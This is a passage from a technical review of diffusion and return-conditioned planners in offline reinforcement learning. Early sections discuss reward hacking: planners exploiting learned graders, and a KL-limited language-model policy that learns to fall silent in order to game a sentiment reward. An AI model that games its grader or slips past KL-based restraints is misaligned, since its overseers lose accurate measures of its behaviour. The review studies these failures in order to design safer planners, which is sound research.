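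They also looked for heavy tails in two language reward models. One of these, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores, but those they found were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those reward models, though they concede that a stronger search might find worse cases. It is only weak evidence about a Diffuser guide, which predicts returns from noisy plans.

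A planner can avoid heavy tails by capping the guide's prediction, for instance at the highest return in the log. However, it then scores all plans with predictions above the cap equally, even if some are much better than others. Kwa and colleagues point out that in stock trading, where real profits are heavy-tailed, a cap would remove the incentive to care about huge gains and losses.

### An uncertain model of behaviour

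The derivation treats p as the distribution of logged behaviour, but the planner only has a learned imitation of it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy kept close to an imitator may not stay close to the people the imitator copies.

One reason is that the KL divergence is asymmetric. Suppose a demonstrator never takes a certain dangerous action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator does very well on the usual training objective. A planner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because it sometimes takes an action that the demonstrator never takes.

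Their main theorem concerns situations the imitator has never seen. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over all computer programs that could have produced the demonstrations and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that fits the demonstrations can be modified to behave identically until some unprecedented event and maximize reward from then on. If the modification takes b extra bits of code, the new program has at least 2^(−b) times the weight of the old one, because both fit the demonstrations equally well. The imitator must therefore assign at least that much probability to reward-maximizing behaviour after the event. A planner can adopt this behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 0.69b nats, however long the behaviour continues.

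The theorem holds no matter how careful the demonstrators were. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty therefore grows extraordinarily slowly as data is added.

No real model is an ideal Bayesian, so they looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral. A copy of Mixtral played a student, and a policy based on Mixtral played a teacher rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They built the policy so that its total KL divergence from the original model over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed budget.

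With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Empty messages from the teacher tend to get empty replies, which count as neutral and score 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages, because once the silence had begun, the original model also gave continued silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the original model does once in about 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way. Another language model chose the original teacher's transcripts over those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time.

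The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a small deviation budget is enough to steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would seldom produce. A per-step limit can hide this because it averages a one-time deviation over a long episode. The experiment doesn't show that maximizing reward is a simple pattern, which the more alarming reading of the theorem depends on.

A diffusion planner faces the first of these problems, since a network that fits the log well will still give some density to trajectories that nobody would produce. It is less clear how far the second problem applies. Diffuser starts again from fresh noise at each step, so it can't be penalized once for an unlikely plan and then continue that plan with little further penalty. But the new plan starts from the state that the old one led to, and if the log has little data near that state, p is a poor guide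 to what the demonstrators would have done there.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. If the true demonstrator is among those models, then a policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble as a possible approximation, but they wouldn't rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

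### Searching for what a grader likes

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made a broader objection to designs in which one part of a system searches for plans that another part, the grader, rates highly. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the system pursues high estimates rather than diamonds, and a plan with a high estimate may produce few diamonds if the grader is wrong. Turner was writing about a very capable agent whose only goal is high ratings, and he thought it a mistake to build one and then try to make the grader foolproof.

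One reply is that a system has to plan with a learned model and a learned estimate of success when it has no good behaviour to imitate and no easy way to practise. Offline planning is often in this position, because the log may contain no trajectory as good as the one required. Another reply is that any design needs correct evaluations of plans, so a design without an explicit grader still has to solve that problem elsewhere. One could also keep the grader and limit the search, as a low guidance scale does. Turner's side answers that safety then depends on a limit that the operators must maintain and the system itself has no reason to preserve.

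In a diffusion planner, the guide is the grader. The objection applies to it in a modest sense, since its gradient points towards higher predicted returns, which may differ from actual returns. The worry about an agent that works against its restraints applies less easily, because Diffuser follows the gradient for a fixed number of denoising steps at a fixed scale and cannot change either.

### Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model

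An experiment by Janner and colleagues seems to separate the effect of the model from the effect of how it is used to plan. When they used Diffuser as the dynamics model inside conventional planners such as MPPI on the locomotion tasks, it did no better than random. With its own guided sampling, Diffuser averages 77.5 on these tasks. They conclude that Diffuser succeeds because it combines modelling and planning, not because its predictions are more accurate.

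Exploitation would explain this result well, because MPPI's noise can produce action sequences that are not in the dataset. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold saw something similar on the HalfCheetah medium data. When they removed MBOP's cloned policy, the return fell slightly below that of a random policy.

But there are at least two other explanations. MPPI may have failed to find good plans, as it did in the mazes even with the true dynamics, though this seems less likely here because the locomotion tasks reward every step of progress. Or Diffuser may be a poor dynamics model. It learned which states and actions occur together in the log, but MPPI uses it to predict the states that follow arbitrary noisy actions. Its predictions could be useless for nearly all sequences of such actions, and the planner would then fail even without favouring overrated plans.

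Janner and colleagues mention the experiment in a single sentence, without scores or settings, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. Like MBOP's ablations, it lacks a comparison of predicted and real returns, which would need to cover both the plans that MPPI chose and random plans from the same sampler. Exploitation should make the predictions much too high for the chosen plans in particular, whereas a model that is just inaccurate should be about as wrong on both.

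## Do generative planners mistake luck for skill?

A guided planner can choose badly even if its trajectory model and its guide are both perfect. A trajectory includes chance events as well as the agent's actions. When a planner generates the two together and steers them towards a high return, it favours trajectories in which the agent was lucky, then takes the actions from those trajectories.

### A bad gamble

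Suppose an agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, or a gamble, which gives 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is −0.4, so the safe action is better. The log contains both actions equally often, so 50% of its trajectories are safe, 5% are winning gambles and 45% are losing gambles.

Guided sampling weights each trajectory by its probability times exp(α × return). At a guidance scale α of 1, the weights are 1.36 for the safe trajectories, 7.42 for the winning gambles and 0.17 for the losing ones. The planner therefore gambles 85% of the time, and 98% of the gambles in its plans win. Its plans have an average return of 4.28, but carrying them out earns −0.19 on average, compared with 0.30 for copying the log.

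The planner could instead weight each action by the exponential of its mean return. It would then gamble only 20% of the time.

| α | Gambles, weighting trajectories by return | Gambles, weighting actions by mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 33% |
| 1 | 85% | 20% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 6% |

Replacing guidance with selection doesn't solve the problem. If the planner draws 32 unguided plans and keeps the one with the highest return, it gambles 81% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 32 plans is a winning gamble.

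This isn't exploitation, because no learned function is wrong and a winning gamble does return 5. Staying close to the data doesn't prevent the mistake, because every plan in the example matches a logged trajectory, and a policy that gambles 85% of the time is only 0.27 nats from the behaviour policy.

### Acting as if chance were a choice

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the error to control as inference, the framework behind Diffuser's guidance. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a trajectory, given that every step was optimal, is proportional to

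[ p(s₁) × product over steps of p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ] × exp(sum of rewards)

The bracketed term is the probability that the environment starts and responds this way. In a deterministic environment, this probability is the same for every possible trajectory from a given start, so only the rewards matter. In a random environment, conditioning on success also changes the odds of chance events. In the example, it raises the probability of winning the gamble from 10% to 98%.

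The same calculation gives the value of a single action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[exp V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. The usual formula has E[V(s′)] as its last term. The gamble is worth 2.72 under the first formula and −0.4 under the second, while the safe action is worth 1 under both.

In Levine's interpretation, the first formula treats the agent as able to influence the environment, with a penalty for departing from the environment's true behaviour. Raising the chance of winning to 98% would lift the gamble's average return to 4.87 but incur a penalty of 2.15 nats, leaving 2.72. He corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change, which restores the ordinary average.

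The error grows with the variance of the returns. If an action's return is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, weighting trajectories gives the action an apparent value of μ + ασ²/2. When α is 0.1, the overestimate is 0.05 for a standard deviation of 1 and 5 for a standard deviation of 10.

A guide can select for luck only if the plan includes the lucky outcome. The critic in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, estimates the average future reward given a sequence of planned states. If the plan includes the state after a win, such a critic correctly scores it at 5. If the plan ends before the outcome is known, the critic averages over wins and losses and scores the gamble at −0.4.

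A return label offers no such protection, because it records what each trajectory earned, including luck. A perfect Decision Diffuser conditioned on the highest return in this log would gamble every time.

Choosing the action in a separate step doesn't necessarily stop a planner from mistaking luck for skill. An and Zhou's DPDP, for example, can choose only actions that can produce the planned next state. If that state is a win and only the gamble can produce it, DPDP has to choose the gamble.

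Conditioning on a goal causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose the logged trajectories are split evenly between an icy path, which reaches the goal 30% of the time, and a dry path, which always does. Of the trajectories that reach the goal, 23% took the icy path. A planner that fills in a path to the goal would therefore take the icy path 23% of the time and fail on 16% of its attempts, even though every plan it generates reaches the goal.

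### Experiments with return-conditioned models

The clearest experiments use sequence models instead of diffusion planners. Decision Transformer predicts the next action from a desired return and recent states and actions. The argument should apply to Decision Diffuser, which also conditions on a return.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested Decision Transformer on three tasks with a maximum average return of 1:

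- **Gambling:** one action always pays 1, and two others are gambles that lose on average. The log contains 100,000 steps of random choices.
- **Connect Four:** the opponent has a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column. Part of the log comes from a policy that always plays there, so some of its wins depend on the opponent's lapse.
- **2048:** the agent slides numbered tiles, which appear at random, and gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The log mixes random and expert play.

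In the gambling task, one bad gamble gives a reward of 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Of the logged trajectories with a return of 1, a third took this gamble and won. A perfect return-conditioned model with a target of 1 therefore takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

The table gives the best average return of each method. ESPER is Paster and colleagues' remedy.

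| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful because, according to the paper's text, the model's average return never exceeded 0.2. The results on the other two tasks fit the theory. CQL solves the gambling task because its critic averages over outcomes. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% of the log to all 5 million steps didn't improve the return-conditioned model, which suggests that its problem was not a shortage of data.

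Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods, including Trajectory Transformer, on a task in which one car follows another along a straight road. Half the time the leading car brakes hard, and half the time it speeds away. The follower can't tell in advance which will happen. The follower earns reward for distance and loses 100 if it crashes. Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions and rewards together and searches for sequences with a high return.

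| Method | Return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest logged return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned return | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
| SPLT (their remedy) | 78.5 | 100% |

When its target was the highest logged return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. A lower target prevented the crashes, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best target by testing values in the simulator, which a purely offline user couldn't do.

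The effect is less clear in more realistic driving. On unseen routes in the CARLA simulator, Decision Transformer with the highest target return completed 92.0% of its drives and behaviour cloning completed 95.3%, but Decision Transformer's figure has a standard deviation of 7.1 points across three training runs. On a harder CARLA benchmark, the same high-target model had 1.7 collisions per kilometre, compared with 4.6 for behaviour cloning, so any harm from optimism was smaller than the benefit of conditioning on a good return.

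### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues prove that a perfect return-conditioned model reliably achieves a target only if knowing the target gives no extra information about how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. A high return usually doesn't meet this condition. ESPER therefore learns to sort the logged trajectories into clusters that don't help a dynamics model predict the next state. It then labels each trajectory with its cluster's average return. In the gamble example, the clusters can separate gambles from safe actions but not wins from losses, so every gamble gets the label −0.4.

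*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) points out that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards and that two very different behaviours can have the same average return. A policy conditioned on that return would blend them. Their method replaces the return with a learned code z that summarizes the future. Given the history and the current action, z must carry no information about the next reward or the next state. A value function V(z) predicts the average return for each code, and the agent samples many codes and uses the one with the highest value.

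V(z) provably equals the return the policy will earn if the code z meets the constraint exactly and the learned functions have no errors. In practice, the method enforces the constraint only through a learned penalty. Choosing the code with the highest value also favours codes that V overrates, so the method can still exploit errors in V even after the optimism about luck is removed.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a slot machine with two arms. The better arm pays out with probability 1 − p and the other with probability p, but the better arm makes up only a fraction p of the logged plays. If p is 0.1, each arm accounts for half the logged wins, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. A return-conditioned policy therefore picks each arm half the time and wins 50% of its plays. The method came close to the best possible rate, which is 90% at this value of p.

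They also tested their method on FrozenLake, a grid where the agent may slip sideways. When the logged data was nearly expert, it did about as well as Decision Transformer. When 70% of the logging policy's actions were random, Decision Transformer barely improved on imitation, while their method still performed reasonably well. Their method also beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise, especially on harder ones such as a humanoid. However, they concede that it still falls short at stitching, which is one of the main attractions of diffusion planners.

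### Separating the policy from the world

Villaflor and colleagues' SPLT trains one model to generate ways of driving and another to generate ways the traffic might respond. Each model has at most 16 codes, so the planner can simulate every combination. It chooses the way of driving whose worst predicted outcome is best.

SPLT plans for the worst case, whereas Levine's correction uses the average. In the gamble example, both choose the safe action. But if the gamble won 99% of the time, it would be worth 4.94 on average, and a worst-case planner would still refuse it. This caution suits driving better than tasks where a loss does little harm. On the first CARLA benchmark, SPLT completed 96.3% of its drives, while IQL, which learns a critic and doesn't plan, completed 99.0%, so a method can deal with chance without separating the two models.

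A planner with an ordinary dynamics model already separates actions from outcomes, but it must also average over the possible outcomes of each action sequence. If it samples one random outcome per sequence and keeps the sequence with the best result, it favors lucky sequences in the same way.

### Voting among plans

*Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) deals with a different kind of randomness, which comes from the planner's own sampling. Some of the sampled plans are impossible. In one maze, 5 of 64 went through walls.

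One method merges plans that pass through similar states into the branches of a tree. Each plan adds weight to the states it visits, and the agent heads for the next state with the most weight. After each step, the method discards the branches not taken and adds new plans. Impossible plans tend to differ from one another, so the states they visit gain little weight. The method raised Diffuser's average from 119.5 to 126.2 on Maze2D and from 77.5 to 81.3 on the locomotion tasks.

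Voting shouldn't be expected to remove a lucky plan, because the plan is possible. In the gamble example, 83% of guided plans contain a winning gamble. A vote among 15 such plans would choose the gamble more than 99.8% of the time, compared with 85% for a single plan. Feng and colleagues didn't test their method in random environments, but by this calculation it would make the problem worse.

More recent work on diffusion planners also considers random environments. *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (2025) reports that diffusion models don't fully satisfy hard constraints, especially when trained on noisy data. Its planner generates several plans and executes the one a learned filter rates most viable. The filter addresses plans that break constraints, which is a separate problem from plans that rely on luck.

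### How far the problem reaches

In a deterministic system, each action sequence has only one outcome from a given state, so a planner can't favor a sequence because it happened to get lucky. Most of the evidence for diffusion planners comes from such systems. Lu and colleagues compared planners on mazes, locomotion and a simulated kitchen, all from D4RL, which Villaflor and colleagues describe as mainly deterministic. High scores on these tasks don't show how a planner would handle random outcomes.

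Many practical tasks are random from the agent's point of view, even if the underlying physics is not. Paster and colleagues give driving and conversation as examples. Another driver's intentions may already be settled, but if the recorded state leaves them out, the planner can still select the trajectories in which that driver happened to give way.

Frequent replanning limits the damage from bad luck when the agent can still change course, but it can't undo a lost gamble or prevent the next one. If the agent faces the same gamble ten times and replans after each, it still gambles 85% of the time and earns an average total of −1.9, compared with 10 for always playing safe. In the car-following test, Decision Transformer also chose a new action at every step using the latest positions and speeds, but with the highest target it never avoided a braking car.

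## How does guidance push plans away from the data?

A guide's gradient points towards a higher predicted return, whether or not an agent could carry out the changed plan. The denoising network pulls the plan back towards trajectories like those in the log. If the guide pulls harder than the network, the finished plan may pass through a wall or contain a movement the robot can't make. This shift away from realistic trajectories is called guidance-induced drift.

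Exact guided sampling could never return a plan that the trajectory model rules out, but Diffuser only approximates it. Drift has three main causes:

- **A wrong guide:** the guide overrates plans unlike those in the log, so its gradient points towards them. This is exploitation, as in the example of the leaning robot.
- **Noisy plans:** the guide has to judge a half-finished plan that could still turn into many different ones.
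- **Large steps:** the guide moves the plan further than the denoising network can correct in the remaining rounds.

To see why step size matters, suppose a planned speed doesn't match the planned positions. Each round of denoising halves the mismatch, and the guide adds 0.02. The mismatch settles at 0.04, or at 0.4 with ten times the guidance scale. A real network may remove less than half of the mismatch per round, because it has only learned to clean up noisy copies of logged plans.

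### What the guide should predict

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, set out what an exact guide would compute. If the clean plans x₀ should have a density proportional to p(x₀) exp(J(x₀)), then the plans x_k at noise level k should have a density proportional to

p_k(x_k) · E[ exp(J(x₀)) | x_k ]

The expectation averages over all the clean plans that the noisy plan could have come from. The gradient of the logarithm has two parts: the gradient of ln p_k, which the denoising network already supplies, and the gradient of ln E[exp(J(x₀)) | x_k], which the guide should supply. But Diffuser trains its guide to minimize squared error, and the prediction that does this is the plain average, E[J(x₀) | x_k].

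If a noisy plan is equally likely to become a plan worth 0 or a plan worth 4, the average is 2, while the exact value is ln((e⁰ + e⁴)/2), or about 3.3. The steering depends on how fast the value rises as the better plan becomes more likely, not on the value itself.

| Chance of the better plan | Slope of the average | Slope of the exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 14.6 |
| 23% | 4 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.9 |
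| 95% | 4 | 1.0 |

The average guide pushes too weakly while the better plan is still unlikely, and too hard once it is likely. Raising the guidance scale compensates for the weak early pushes but also strengthens the later ones, which were already too strong.

The size of the error depends on the guidance scale times the spread of the returns. At a scale of 0.1, the exact value in this example is equivalent to a return of 2.2, close to the average of 2.

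Some planners avoid training a guide on noisy plans by estimating the clean plan and scoring that estimate with an ordinary return predictor. But the estimate is an average of possible plans, and averaging routes to the left and right of an obstacle gives a plan that hits it.

In 2023, Cheng Lu and colleagues proposed contrastive energy prediction to train a guide with the exact value. Training takes a batch of logged plans, adds noise to each, and uses the guide to score the noisy versions. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to get shares. The target shares are proportional to the exponentials of the clean plans' returns. For two plans with returns of 0 and 4, the targets are 1.8% and 98.2%.

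This works because training averages the exponentials instead of the returns. A noisy plan that is equally likely to have come from either of the two plans has an average weight of (1 + 54.6)/2, or 27.8. With a large enough batch, the guide learns the exact score, ln 27.8, or about 3.3. It may also add the same constant to every score, but that doesn't change the gradient.

Contrastive energy prediction corrects how the guide handles noise but not errors in the returns, so if the returns come from a learned critic, the guide will reproduce the critic's mistakes. In a random environment, even an exact guide with correct returns favours plans whose high returns depend on luck, because it uses the formula that overvalued the gamble in Levine's analysis. There is also little evidence on how well the method works for whole plans. Lu and colleagues, a different group, classify it as a diffusion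 policy, not a planner.

### Does the error grow with the size of the plan?

Lee and Choi call the distance between the exact gradient and the average guide's gradient the guidance gap. They claim that for some noisy plans the gap is at least

c √d / √(1 − m_k)

where d is how many numbers the plan contains, m_k is the share of the original plan's variance left at noise level k, and c is a constant. A 32-step Hopper plan has 448 numbers and a 384-step maze plan has 2,304, so this lower bound would be 2.3 times as large for the maze.

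The proof doesn't establish this. In the proof, the gap is the average of a random noise vector multiplied by a number δ that depends on the return, and the argument relies on the noise vector having a length of about √d. But noise vectors point in different directions and mostly cancel out when averaged. The length of the average can't exceed the typical (root-mean-square) size of δ, however large d is. The gap can also be zero, because the two gradients are identical if the data are normally distributed and the return is linear, as in the guide's predictions for the leaning robot.

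The gap therefore grows with √d only if δ also grows. δ could grow on long tasks, where returns sum many rewards and often vary more. So the claim may be roughly right in practice, but it doesn't follow from the number of dimensions alone.

### Detecting impossible plans

A planner could also check whether a plan has drifted from the data. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) proposes a test called the restoration gap. The test adds noise to a finished plan, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and measures the distance between the original and restored plans, averaged over several repeats with different noise. The distance should be small for a realistic plan and larger for an impossible one, because the model should turn the impossible plan into something more like the logged data.

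The restoration gap can catch a case that Boney and colleagues' denoising penalty misses. Suppose half the logged drivers pass an obstacle at −1 and half at +1, and a plan drives straight into it at 0. Adding noise moves the plan off centre, and denoising then takes it to −1 or +1, which gives a gap of 1. How well the test works depends on the noise level. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a plan that starts at +1 nearly always returns there, and its average gap is only 0.07. With a standard deviation of 2, it often ends up on the other side, and its average gap rises to 0.80, almost as large as the crashing plan's.

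Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold keeps both false alarms and missed detections rare. However, the proof assumes that the network's log-density gradient is small for every realistic plan and much larger for every impossible one, so the network must already be able to tell them apart. In a large maze, plans with larger restoration gaps performed worse, and the gap predicted performance better than two scores based on distance from the data.

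They then use the test to guide the sampler. A second network, the gap predictor, learns to estimate the restoration gap of a noisy plan, and the planner follows the gradient of

predicted return − β × predicted gap

On block stacking, this raised Diffuser's average score from 48.8 to 58.2. But the gap predictor is another learned function that the sampler can exploit, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. When they gave the planner a larger budget in the large maze, it found plans that the gap predictor wrongly rated as realistic, and performance fell.

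Their remedy relies on the idea that several transitions together usually make a plan unrealistic, so the gap predictor is more likely to be wrong when the predicted gap depends heavily on a single transition. They add a penalty for such uneven dependence, which raised the large-maze score from 135.4 to 143.9 and the block-stacking average to 61.0 but made little difference on the locomotion tasks.

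### Moving plans back towards the data

Lee and Choi's method, LoMAP, moves the plan back towards the logged trajectories after every guided step, without training another network. It works as follows:

1. It estimates the clean plan from the current noisy one.
2. It finds the logged trajectories most similar to that estimate.
3. It adds noise to those trajectories until they match the current noise level.
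4. It uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary, and keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance.
5. It projects the plan onto those directions and discards the rest.

For example, suppose a plan has only two numbers, and they are equal in all the similar trajectories. If the guide has moved the plan to (1, 0.4), the projection moves it to (0.7, 0.7), where the two are equal again.

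However, the projection doesn't limit how far the plan can move along a permitted direction. It would turn (10, 9.4) into (9.7, 9.7), even if no logged number exceeds 1. If the similar trajectories differ in how far the robot leans forward, the guide can still make the robot lean far enough to fall.

The table gives average normalized scores for Diffuser alone and with each correction.

| Tasks | Diffuser | With gap guidance | With LoMAP |
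|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D (3 datasets) | 119.5 | 125.3 | 136.3 |
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 77.5 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 13.3 | 18.2 | 34.2 |

LoMAP also raised the AntMaze average of Hierarchical Diffuser from 55.3 to 86.7. That planner's subgoals often led through walls, and LoMAP made such routes less common.

Lee and Choi also checked whether plans in the large maze passed through walls. When each planner generated 10 plans for each pair of start and goal positions, Diffuser produced at least one such plan for 50% of the pairs and LoMAP for 35%. With 30 plans per pair, the figures were 66% and 38%. LoMAP's figure barely rose with three times as many plans, so its failures seem to be concentrated in certain pairs.

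These maze results don't show that LoMAP corrects drift caused by a guide, because Diffuser uses no return guide in Maze2D. The impossible plans must come from errors in the trajectory model or from fixing the start and goal.

The locomotion tasks do use a return guide. On these tasks, Lee and Choi used the true dynamics to measure the squared error between each planned next state and the state the planned action would actually produce. LoMAP reduced this error on all nine datasets, by 8% to 39%. This result is more relevant to guidance, but the measured error still combines the guide's effect with the trajectory model's own errors. Measuring it at several guidance scales, including zero, would separate the two.

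### Safe plans that a robot can't follow

A guide can also steer a plan away from danger. In *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, Yang, Lee and Han (2026) argue that strong safety guidance can make a plan physically impossible, a failure they call manifold rupture. They prove that a plan will, on average, move further from the realistic trajectories if the safety correction pushes it away from them sufficiently harder than the denoising network can pull it back. The proof doesn't depend on the correction's purpose, so it would also apply to a return guide.

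In 100 maze episodes, the median ratio of the safety correction's size to that of the denoising network's own gradient was 78.7 when the correction was active, and the largest ratio exceeded 4,000. The correction was therefore seldom small relative to the gradient. However, these figures don't show that the theorem's condition held, because they include any part of the correction that moved the plan along the realistic trajectories rather than away from them.

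Yang and colleagues then placed a circular unsafe region near a narrow corner of the large maze. SafeDiffuser corrects the plan during denoising to keep it out of the region. The margin in the table is the shortest distance between the planned path and the region, and is negative if the path enters the region.

| Planner | Reaches goal safely | Hits a wall | Enters unsafe region | Planned margin |
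|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 52% | 26% | 21% | −0.92 |
| Classifier guidance | 52% | 26% | 21% | −0.92 |
| SafeDiffuser | 36% | 40% | 23% | 0.01 |
| G2SD | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.77 |

SafeDiffuser's plans avoided the unsafe region, but the agent still entered it about as often as with Diffuser. An agent that can't follow a safe plan may end up somewhere unsafe. The agent also hit walls more often with SafeDiffuser, but the difference is only about two standard errors, so it isn't conclusive. Classifier guidance gave almost the same results as Diffuser, which suggests that this guide was too weak to have much effect.

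G2SD chooses a safe route before any denoising starts. It groups the logged states into nodes and connects two nodes only if some logged trajectory went from one to the other within a fixed number of steps. It then removes the unsafe nodes, finds the best remaining route based on distance and how often the log contains each transition, and uses a diffusion model to fill in the short segments between nodes. In the paper that proposed G2SD, the success rate fell from 98% to 80% when the route search considered only distance.

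They also replaced the diffusion segments with simple curves and straight lines in Walker2D. The plans still satisfied the safety limit, but the best of them scored 0.02, compared with 0.50 for the diffusion segments. The robot couldn't walk along these paths because they didn't account for balance and contact with the ground.

G2SD depends on a learned network to group states. If the network groups two states that allow different movements, the graph may contain a route that no agent can follow. Yang and colleagues expect this to be a problem for manipulation, where the next possible movement depends on the object as well as the robot.

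### Guiding a plan or choosing among several

A planner doesn't have to steer at all if a critic chooses among unguided plans. In their study of more than 6,000 diffusion models, Lu and colleagues compared this with guided sampling on D4RL's Maze2D, AntMaze and Kitchen tasks, keeping the rest of the planner the same. In Kitchen, a robot arm has to complete several household tasks in sequence. They compared three methods:

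- **Selection:** the planner generates 50 plans without guidance, and a critic trained on clean logged plans picks the best.
- **Classifier guidance:** the gradient of a return predictor steers the sampling, as in Diffuser. They tried guidance scales from 0.001 to 10 on each task.
- **Classifier-free guidance:** the planner asks for a high return, as in Decision Diffuser. They tuned both the guidance strength and the requested return on each task.

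Selection did best overall, although classifier-free guidance was slightly better in Kitchen. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the maze datasets contain many nearly optimal trajectories, while most of the Kitchen data are far from optimal. If 5% of a model's plans are good, 50 samples will include at least one good plan 92% of the time. If only one plan in 1,000 is good, the chance falls to 5%, and guidance can help more.

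They tested the finding again on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robotic hand. The expert datasets come from a policy that solves the task. The cloned datasets contain human demonstrations and the behaviour of a policy that imitates them.

| Dataset | Selection | Classifier-free guidance | Classifier guidance | No guidance or selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, cloned | 1.5 | 12.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
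| Door, expert | 104.7 | 103.5 | 104.3 | 103.7 |
| Hammer, cloned | 11.9 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Hammer, expert | 125.8 | 106.7 | 110.4 | 105.7 |
| Pen, cloned | 80.2 | 74.7 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| Pen, expert | 122.2 | 128.2 | 107.9 | 105.8 |
| Relocate, cloned | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relocate, expert | 108.9 | 108.2 | 107.0 | 106.8 |
| Average | 69.5 | 67.7 | 62.0 | 60.9 |

Classifier guidance, which Diffuser uses, improved the average by only 1.1 points over plain sampling. Selection's lead over classifier-free guidance is only 1.8 points and depends on the expert hammer data. Without that dataset, classifier-free guidance would be slightly ahead. Classifier-free guidance also scored clearly higher on the expert pen data, where the explanation based on data quality would predict that selection does better.

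When Lu and colleagues tuned Decision Diffuser separately for each Adroit task, it averaged 71.2, slightly more than selection. They tried 35 combinations of guidance strength and requested return. Someone with only logged data would have no reliable way to choose among them, whereas selection has neither setting to tune.

Tuning matters partly because a fixed target return can be impossible to reach. Lu and colleagues found that always asking for the highest logged return could produce unrealistic or unstable plans. Late in an episode, for example, there may be too little time left to earn that return.

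The experiment doesn't show why guidance does worse than selection. Selection avoids both noisy evaluation and large steps, because the critic only scores finished plans. Comparing an average guide with an exact one, at the same scale and with the same trajectory model, would show how much of the gap comes from noisy evaluation.

### What a critic can still exploit

Selection can still favor plans that the critic overrates, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows this in the large maze. With only one candidate, the planner often misses the good routes. With 500 or 5,000, it tends to choose plans that are unlike the data and that the critic greatly overrates. More candidates also raise the limit on how much selection can increase any one plan's probability.

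A maze critic may also systematically score impossible plans above feasible ones. In Lu and colleagues' mazes, the agent loses one point per step, so the critic learns to score shorter routes higher. A route through a wall is shorter than a route around it, and the critic's training data contain no examples of agents walking through walls. With 30 candidates from Diffuser, Lee and Choi found at least one route through a wall for 66% of the pairs of start and goal positions. A critic that scores plans mainly by length would pick that route. Diffusion Veteran's high maze scores suggest that this happens less with a better trajectory model, but the critic itself does not rule it out.

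The planner could instead sample a candidate with probability proportional to exp(α × predicted value). This makes the choice less sensitive to the highest predicted value, but it brings back a parameter to tune, α.

### Learned starting noise, tree search and transition models

*Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning* learns which starting noise leads to good plans, as an alternative to both guidance and selection. It leaves the diffusion model unchanged and makes denoising deterministic, so each starting noise leads to one plan. It replaces the standard normal distribution of the noise with a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on the current state. Training maximizes the critic's rating of the resulting plans, minus a penalty for moving away from the standard normal.

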